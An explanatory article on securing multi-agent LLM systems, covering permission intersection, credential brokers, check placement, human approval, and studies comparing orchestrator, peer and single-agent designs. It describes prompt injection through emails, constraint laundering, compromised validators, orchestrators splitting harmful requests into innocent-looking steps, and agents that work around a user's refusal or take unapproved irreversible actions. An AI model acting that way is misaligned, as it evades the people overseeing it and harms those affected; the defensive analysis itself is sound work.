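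The rule also blocks some legitimate work. If the summary should show which invoices the company has already paid, a worker has to read the ledger, but the user doesn't have permission to read it. Similarly, Hardy's compiler had to record statistics in a directory where its users could not write, which a strict intersection would have prevented. A system therefore needs a separate identity, with its own small set of permissions, for work it does on its own behalf.

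Some rules are constraints rather than permissions, such as "no payments to new suppliers". Besanson warns that an agent bound by such a rule could get around it by passing the work to an agent without the rule, and calls this constraint laundering. The proposed remedy is to pass the rules down with the task. If a worker lacks the information to check a rule, it is checked at the last point in the chain that has the information.

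### Permissions the orchestrator keeps

The intersection rule limits what workers can do for the orchestrator, but it leaves the orchestrator's own standing permissions in place. In the invoice case, the orchestrator still has credentials for sending and paying after the workflow aborts. If it calls the payment service directly and the service checks only the credential, the payment goes through. The rule also leaves a gap when a scheduled job runs with no user behind it, because the orchestrator is then first in the chain and the calculation starts from its full set of permissions.

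A developer can reduce standing permissions by keeping powerful credentials from the orchestrator. A broker, a separate program without a language model, can issue a credential for each task directly to the worker that needs it. For the invoice summary, the broker would give the inbox worker permission to read invoices for ten minutes and give no agent a payment credential. The orchestrator could still tell the finance worker to pay, but that worker would be unable to. This works only if the user's request or a fixed rule determines which credentials the broker issues. If the broker issues whatever the orchestrator requests, the orchestrator has as much authority as before.

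Some credentials let their holder narrow them before passing them on. Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, which carry restrictions on how, when and by whom they may be used. An orchestrator with a macaroon for the inbox could add "only messages from March" and "expires at 10:15" before passing it to a worker. The worker can add further restrictions but can't remove the orchestrator's. The email service must be able to interpret each restriction, but few services support one such as "for this task only".

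*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people often give agents their own passwords or long-lived access keys because that is the fastest way to get an agent working. These keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs, and anyone who finds one can use it. NIST instead recommends short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens that only the intended service accepts.

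Short expiry makes long tasks depend on the broker that renews their credentials. If credentials last ten minutes, a half-hour task needs two renewals, and the work stops if the broker is down at either of them. Even a ten-minute credential outlasts a two-minute task, staying valid for eight minutes after the task ends unless the broker revokes it.

### Where to put the check

A credential limits an agent only if something checks it before each action. An instruction in the orchestrator's prompt, such as "never pay without approval", doesn't do this, because the model that reads the instruction also reads the attacker's email. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank instructions by authority reduces violations, but they argue that a separate control has to make the final decision. They compare six places for it:

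| Where the check sits | What it can examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | Tool names and arguments | Calls that take another route |
| In the software that runs the orchestrator | The task, the step and the worker | Anything outside that framework |
| In a wrapper around a tool | The tool's arguments | Hidden side effects |
| In a gateway in front of several tools | The requested object and the token's contents | The task's purpose and any untrusted text behind the request |
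| In a sandbox | Files, network access and processes | Whether an email or payment suits the task |
| In the service itself | The exact operation and record | Everyone in the chain except the credential's holder |

Checks near the service are harder to bypass than checks near the model, but they usually have less information about the task. In the invoice case, the payment service could refuse only if the request included the permissions of the whole chain and the service used those instead of the finance worker's own. Besanson makes this a requirement for tools. Without it, the orchestrator's software calculates the intersection of those permissions, but the service doesn't enforce it.

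Even a good check on each call can miss a harmful combination of calls, such as reading personnel files and then emailing them outside the company. To prevent this, the check has to track where information came from. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on combining information one of the main unsolved problems.

### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-authored by cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and refusing access to any agent that is not in a trusted registry. Powerful actions should require credentials issued at the moment of use, and a central policy service should decide on each request. Under the guidance, agents must not change their own privileges,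 and they may delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

One of its scenarios shows why a single check at startup is not enough. An organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access to a customer support system. An attacker later takes over the component, and the support agent keeps relying on its old authorisation decisions. The attacker reaches account functions, then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

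The guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Much current use already goes beyond this limit. The guidance applies established security principles to agents, but presents no experiments on how well those principles work for them.

NIST's own guidance is less advanced. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) is a draft proposal for a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. In August, NIST was still planning the project's publications.

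### An experiment with tokens and a policy check

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested whether such controls still work when an agent has been compromised. Their system passes each task through four components. A Supervisor written in ordinary code routes the task, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects the action, and an Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator use the same Gemma 4 model. Of the 60 test tasks, 36 were safe and 24 unsafe.

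The defended version adds two checks before the Executor acts. The approval must come with a signed token valid for one task and one use, and a separate policy check must confirm that the action is allowed on the data in question. This check receives only the action and its scope, so text that misleads the Validator can't reach it.

In the first attack, which the researchers call memory poisoning, they replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything and could sign valid tokens. All the unsafe tasks reached execution without the defences, and none did with them, even though the Validator was still compromised. The defences blocked no safe tasks in this test. These results held across three random seeds, for a total of 72 trials of unsafe tasks in each condition.

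The researchers then tested each defence alone. The policy check stopped every unsafe action, while the token stopped none because the attacker had the signing key. They ran this comparison with only one seed, but that matters little here because an attacker with the key can always produce a valid signature, and a fixed policy gives the same result every time.

A signature proves that someone with the key approved this exact request and that nobody has altered it since. A single-use number prevents an attacker from submitting the same approval twice. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer was entitled to approve the request or had good reasons to. Safin and colleagues did not test an attacker without the key, the case where the token should help most.

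The result of zero unsafe actions is less impressive than it sounds because the policy in the main test was a copy of the labels that marked each task as safe or unsafe, so it could not be wrong. The researchers also found no unsafe executions when they used a handwritten list of permitted actions, but the same group had written the tasks. The experiment shows that a correct policy can stop a compromised agent from taking unsafe actions, but writing a correct policy for a company with thousands of kinds of action is much harder.

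In a second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fake approval. The Validator treated the approval as suspicious and rejected 49.1% of the safe tasks. The token and the policy check could not prevent these rejections, because they act only after the Validator approves a task. Adding an Observer, an extra model call that removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the text, cut wrongful rejections to 7.4%. It also led the Validator to approve 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, but the policy check stopped them all. The fake approvals were conspicuous, so the Observer might miss subtler ones more often.

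### Separate readers, planners and executors

An orchestrator's authority comes from its permissions and from deciding which agents act and whose answers count. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing the work among an Orchestrator, a Reader and an Actuator. In the invoice case, the Reader would read emails but could not act on them, the Actuator could pay but would never read emails, and the Orchestrator would plan the work without reading emails or making payments.

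This keeps the attacker's text away from the agent that can pay, but the Reader's report can still carry the attacker's request to the Orchestrator, as in the hijacking experiments. The separation is much stronger if the Actuator accepts only a fixed form with an invoice number, a supplier and an amount, and code checks these against a list of approved invoices. Separating the agents adds handovers, which increase delay and the number of model calls. A fixed form also can't handle unusual cases, such as an invoice that the company has agreed to pay in two parts.

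A stricter version fixes the plan before any agent reads untrusted text. Surapani and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system that derives the steps from the user's request and runs them in a special interpreter. For "summarise my invoices", the steps might be to find the invoices, extract the amounts and write the summary. An email can't add a payment to that plan, even if a model reading it concludes that a payment is necessary. It could still put a false amount into the summary. The system also can't change its plan in response to something useful in an email.

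### Agreement among several agents

The Australian guidance recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by several agents and a person when the stakes are high. The benefit depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of harmful actions and wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
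|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Requiring unanimity is safest, but it blocks about one in seven legitimate actions. With three checkers, either rule also costs about three times as much as a single check, and waiting for the slowest checker adds delay.

If the three checkers use the same model and read the same misleading report, they may all miss the same harmful actions. In the worst case, they catch no more than one checker would, and 10% of harmful actions still get through. Elina similarly notes that language models that judge other agents can share the weaknesses of the systems they assess. Using different models helps, but giving the checkers different evidence may help more. For example, one checker could read the original invoice while another looks up the supplier's bank details.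 In Mao and colleagues' experiments, consulting more workers often produced more support for the risky one.

### Fixed contracts at handovers

Ordinary code can enforce a contract at a handover between agents, which takes some decisions away from models altogether. The orchestrator can't overrule such a check by trusting the wrong worker. In Elina's Maat, one rule caught a product priced at €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 on three marketplaces, and another stopped an insurance payout of €1,310 when the policy allowed €810.

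Elina scored the simulated workflows on seven checks, with and without Maat. With Maat, scores were 7.7% to 29.1% higher in five of the six workflows and barely changed in software development, where the agents often went back to the original requirements. But this comparison leaves out the runs that Maat stopped by mistake. For hospital triage, it uses only 9 of 25 pairs of runs. When Elina counted the mistaken halts as failed work, most of the workflows did worse with Maat.

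Maat can save money by stopping a faulty run early, because the later agents never start. In the same selected comparison, the cost of model calls fell by 17% to 53% in four workflows. Stopping correct work also saves money, so a lower bill doesn't show that a contract is working. The first version of the paper reported gains in all six workflows, but some of its scoring programs mistakenly counted any early halt as a prevented error.

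Reasonable rules can cause false alarms. Maat treated "no known allergies" as a missing answer, and because the contract called for a payout, it stopped insurance agents that had correctly refused a claim. Missed errors are harder to notice, because a false statement passes if it breaks no rule. Contracts are therefore best for amounts, identities and limits that have a known correct value, and offer little protection against a bad argument or a misleading summary.

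### Human approval

The last control is to require a person's approval for actions that are hard or impossible to undo. The Australian guidance gives resetting systems and deleting critical records as examples. It also says that designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent could exempt itself if it made that decision.

Besanson distinguishes actions that need everyone's approval, such as a purchase that an employee, a manager and the finance department must all approve, from those that any one qualified person can approve, such as an emergency override by a senior doctor. The default is to require everyone's approval, because otherwise an agent could go ahead with whichever approval is easiest to get.

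Human approval takes a lot of time. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), some users face hundreds of requests in a session. At ten seconds each, 300 requests would take 50 minutes. Many people avoid this by letting the agent approve everything automatically. Among 290 reports of agents mishandling files, problems with user review contributed to 105, and 80 of those involved automatic approval.

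People who do read the requests may not be able to judge them. In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour and can't explain the difference, but it gives little reason to expect warnings about risk to make people more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) attributes repeated approval to habit, fatigue and time pressure rather than growing trust.

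Fewer and clearer approval requests should help. Surapani and colleagues propose showing the user the exact action, the data involved and the sources that led to it, and letting the user narrow the request as well as approve or deny it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action is reversible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, which is to approve a whole plan once instead of each step. A plan to "pay the three approved invoices" is much easier to judge than thirty separate tool calls. But the user approves the plan before the agent has read anything that might mislead it, so code has to refuse any later action outside the plan.

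An approval gate also can't cover an action that nobody expected. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. To require approval for that action, the user would have had to anticipate it. If the booking system had let customers change only their own entries, it would probably have blocked the removal, whatever the user had approved.

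A user's refusal may not stop an agent either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents that are denied permission look for another way to do the task. If a user refuses a command to delete a folder, the agent might write a short program that deletes the same files. A refusal therefore has to block the result, for example by making the folder read-only, and not just the first command.

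## Is a central orchestrator safer than the alternatives?

A central orchestrator makes a multi-agent system easier to supervise, but tests so far don't show that it makes the system safer in general. Which design best resists misuse depends on the task and the model. Much of the supervision advantage comes from having one place where ordinary software can enforce limits, and a system can have such a place without giving a language model the final say.

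### The case for and against a hub

An orchestrator with ten workers has ten channels of communication, whereas ten peers that can all message each other have 45. Software that checks budgets, inspects results or halts the work therefore has fewer channels to cover when there is an orchestrator. The record of a run is also easier to read. Yan and colleagues point out that the orchestrator's messages summarize the run compactly, because they include its progress assessments and changes of plan. In a peer system, an investigator has to piece together that information from many conversations.

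Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, argue that hierarchical supervision fits existing company controls best because it makes responsibility clear and simplifies retries and rollback. They consider peer-to-peer collaboration harder to audit. They argue from the architecture and did not measure how often either design fails.

The same hub is also a single point of failure. Reid and colleagues (2025) warn that an orchestrator's weaknesses can become bottlenecks for the whole system, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) adds that this risk grows with the number of agents. The hub is also a valuable target for attackers. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded slightly less often than attacks passed between agents (28% versus 31%), but they did the most damage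 per success.

Reid and colleagues do not favour peers overall. They rate a swarm of peers as more exposed than a central system to conformity bias, where agents reinforce each other's errors, and to agents' wrong assumptions about what the others know. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured failure rates.

### A comparison of five designs

Kim and colleagues measured how often different designs complete their tasks. They tested a single agent, independent agents, a central orchestrator, peer-to-peer debate and a hybrid of the last two. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, though one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. This gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout, and the multi-agent designs had three workers or peers.

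The table shows the single agent's success rate and the relative change with each team. On the financial tasks, for example, +80.8% means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Central | Peer-to-peer | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
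| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the central design did 19.2% worse than a single agent and the independent one did 1.7% better.

The financial questions divide naturally. One worker can read the news, another can read the company's regulatory filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. PlanCraft tasks, which are set in Minecraft, don't divide this way. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The central system gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although only the crafting needed doing separately.

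Across all six benchmarks, the single agent succeeded at an average of 45.5% of tasks and the central system at 44.0%. The paper's summary gives 46.6% and 46.3%, but those figures match the averages across only four of the benchmarks. In both sets of figures, using a central orchestrator did not raise the average success rate. Peers also did better than the central system on three of the five benchmarks in the table.

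The study was meant to give every design the same amount of computation, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. Central systems averaged 27.7 turns and single agents averaged 7.2, so an equal budget would have left each turn in a central system with about a quarter as many tokens as a single agent's turn. But the paper reports that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token. That would be impossible if both designs used the same number of tokens and succeeded about equally often, so the budgets may not have matched as closely as intended.

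If the budgets did match, the results show the effect of coordination without extra spending. Companies often give a larger team a larger budget, and the results don't show what such a team can do.

### Do independent agents make 17 times as many errors?

People often quote this study's finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and central systems only 4.4 times. The single agent already failed more than half of its tasks, so the first figure cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as many tasks.

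Kim and colleagues define a separate task-level factor as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. On SWE-bench Verified, independent agents failed 55.6% of tasks and the single agent failed 47.8%, a factor of 1.16. They put these factors at about 1.1 to 1.3.

Kim and colleagues estimated the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 from the tokens in recorded runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Peer-to-peer systems scored 7.8 and hybrids 5.1. It is hard to say exactly what the measure captures, because independent agents have the highest score even though they don't coordinate, and the paper records no coordination failures for them.

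The order of the scores is still plausible, because only the independent agents have no check on each other's mistakes. The paper's error counts also support this order. Agents left out information they needed at a rate of 8.3% in central systems, 11.2% among peers and 24.1% among independent agents.

But once Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors, error amplification had no statistically significant relationship with success (p = 0.658). Their analysis gave each design the same amplification value on every benchmark, so it could not easily separate amplification from other differences between designs. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives error amplification mathematically from how agents are connected. This theory matches published benchmarks only in its general pattern, so it doesn't support a figure as specific as 17.2.

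### How well the study predicts the best design

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict success from the language model's ability, the task and how the agents coordinate. It explained about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out when fitting it (cross-validated R² = 0.373).

A simpler version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360. The coordination measures together added only 0.013, which is small compared with the variation in R² of about 0.17 between rounds of testing. The study is good evidence that the right design depends on the task, but it only weakly supports any formula for choosing that design.

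The formula did identify the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three and was wrong each time. A central or peer-to-peer system did best, with success rates 7% to 41% above the single agent's.

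The paper calls its most robust finding "capability saturation", meaning that extra agents help less once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The p-value cited for this, 0.004, belongs to a different term in the statistical model, which shows only that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for teams. Under the same correction for having just six benchmarks, the saturation term has a p-value of 0.105. Saturation may still be real, since the 45% threshold fitted 94% of the model and benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But the threshold is not a reliable rule, because adding an orchestrator made results worse on Terminal-Bench even though the single agent scored only 34.4%.

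### Which design resists misuse?

A system that completes more tasks may also complete more harmful ones. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often systems carried out harmful requests from a malicious user. In the main comparison, every agent used GPT-4o, and each team had four specialists. One design was a chain, in which agents worked in a fixed order and each received the previous agent's output.

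| Harmful tasks completed | Single agent | Central | Chain | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing (100 tasks) | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Writing malicious code (160 tasks) | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Using a desktop computer (44 tasks) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The central design was the riskiest for browsing but the safest team design for the other two kinds of task. The desktop results rest on very few cases, since the percentages correspond to two, four, seven and six completed tasks.

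In the browser test, the orchestrator broke a harmful request into small steps such as clicking a button or filling in a field. A worker given one of these steps was unlikely to recognise the request's purpose. Peers could see the whole goal, and they refused 78% of requests at the planning stage, compared with 45% for the central system.

The orchestrator alone does not explain the difference. An orchestrator with a single worker completed only 5% of the harmful browsing tasks, half as many as an agent working alone. The rate rose sharply when the orchestrator divided the work among specialists. Telling each worker the purpose of its step might therefore help, though the study didn't test this directly.

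The peers' caution also lowered their success on legitimate browsing tasks, to 81.0% compared with 97.6% for the central system. When the peers shared a full history of the work, their success rose to 97.6% as well, and they completed 8% of the harmful tasks. On the desktop tasks, however, sharing the history raised their rate of harmful completions from 13.6% to 18.2%.

The choice of model can matter more than the design. *ORBIT* (2026), by Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, found that GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks and none of the coding tasks, however the roles were divided. Moving the open-weight model Qwen3-235B from a single agent to a system with a central orchestrator raised its rate of harmful browsing from 17% to 36%. Adding safety instructions to that system's prompts cut the rate to 7%, lower than that of the single agent without such instructions.

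These comparisons cover only openly harmful user requests. They don't show which design best resists a hostile web page or a false report from a worker, and the hijacking experiments suggest that a central orchestrator can be very vulnerable to both.

### How each design fails to stop

Peer agents can keep going because none of them has the authority to end the discussion. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most conversations between two models became repetitive and stayed that way for many turns, until they reached the 25-turn cap. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) describes peers that hand a task back and forth, each waiting for the other to confirm it.

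Requiring unanimous agreement can make runaway loops among peer agents worse. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), which presents a way to exhaust the computing budgets of automated scams, deliberately gives three peers incompatible standards for accepting an answer. They can never all agree, so only an outside limit ends the exchange. Even real agreement is a poor signal to stop. As *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) explains, agents may agree by coincidence and then change their answers after reading each other's reasoning.

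Peers can also fail by waiting for each other. In *DPBench* (2026), agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash competed for shared resources and reached deadlock about 90% of the time. In a deadlock, each agent holds something that another one needs, so none can continue. Instructing the agents to take resources in a fixed order cut the rate to about zero without an orchestrator. Three rounds of messages before each action did the same, but a single round made no difference.

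An orchestrator can end a pointless discussion at once, but only if it recognises that the discussion is pointless. Relying on its judgement is a serious weakness, because annotators in one study of central systems blamed the orchestrator for about two thirds of the failures. However, the quality of the answer may depend more on the workers' ability than on the orchestrator's. Kim and colleagues tested three pairings of a strong and a weak model from the same company, and in each one the team scored two to five percentage points higher with the strong model as the workers. Each comparison used 100 questions, so the individual differences could be due to chance.

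No controlled test seems to have compared how often each design fails to stop. Kim and colleagues limited central systems to five rounds and peer systems to three, so neither could run indefinitely. A fair test would give each design the same tasks, including some with no answer, and a very high emergency limit. It would record how much work each did after further work had become useless.

A hard limit works with or without a central orchestrator. In *POIROT* (2026), agents consult each other to find out which of them caused a failure, and each may make up to eight model calls. An agent that hasn't voted by then is told to vote immediately, so the agents don't decide how long the discussion lasts.

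### Alternatives for different tasks

A single agent is usually the best starting point when each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft's building tasks or tracing one bug through a program. One turn limit covers the whole run, and there are no workers to lose track of. But a single agent can still have too much authority. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) points out that it, too, concentrates permissions and information in one place. Removing the orchestrator does little to reduce that risk if the same agent reads strangers' emails and makes payments.

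A coded workflow is a better choice for a routine task with known steps, such as extracting amounts from invoices and comparing them with orders. The workflow is a fixed pipeline that calls a model only where it needs one. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) gives a medical example in which two models independently judge whether a patient's notes indicate sepsis. They exchange their reasoning and reconsider until they agree or reach the maximum number of rounds. If they still disagree, the code returns "unknown".

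That workflow's structure prevents the two models from deadlocking, and a counter limits the rounds, but each model call still needs its own time limit. Reid and colleagues note that coded workflows can also pass errors along. If the first model misreads an invoice, every later step may run as planned but use the wrong amount. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless consider such pipelines easier to evaluate than peer collaboration, because a developer can check the output of each stage.

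Peer-to-peer exchange is most promising for open-ended searches where agents benefit from trying different approaches, as in Kim and colleagues' web research tasks. It needs a fixed number of rounds and a rule for what happens if the agents disagree.

An orchestrator is most useful when a task splits into parallel parts that nobody can list in advance. Someone investigating a company merger, for example, may discover halfway through that a subsidiary in another country needs its own search. A coded workflow might have no step for that, and a single agent would have to run the searches one after another.

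A central orchestrator can still have limited powers. It could choose what to investigate and combine the findings, while separate software handles the budget, permissions, cancellation and policy checks. A misled orchestrator could then waste its allowance or write a bad report, but it couldn't raise its own budget or approve its own payment. The separate software adds delay and upkeep, which may not be worthwhile for a system that only reads public web pages.
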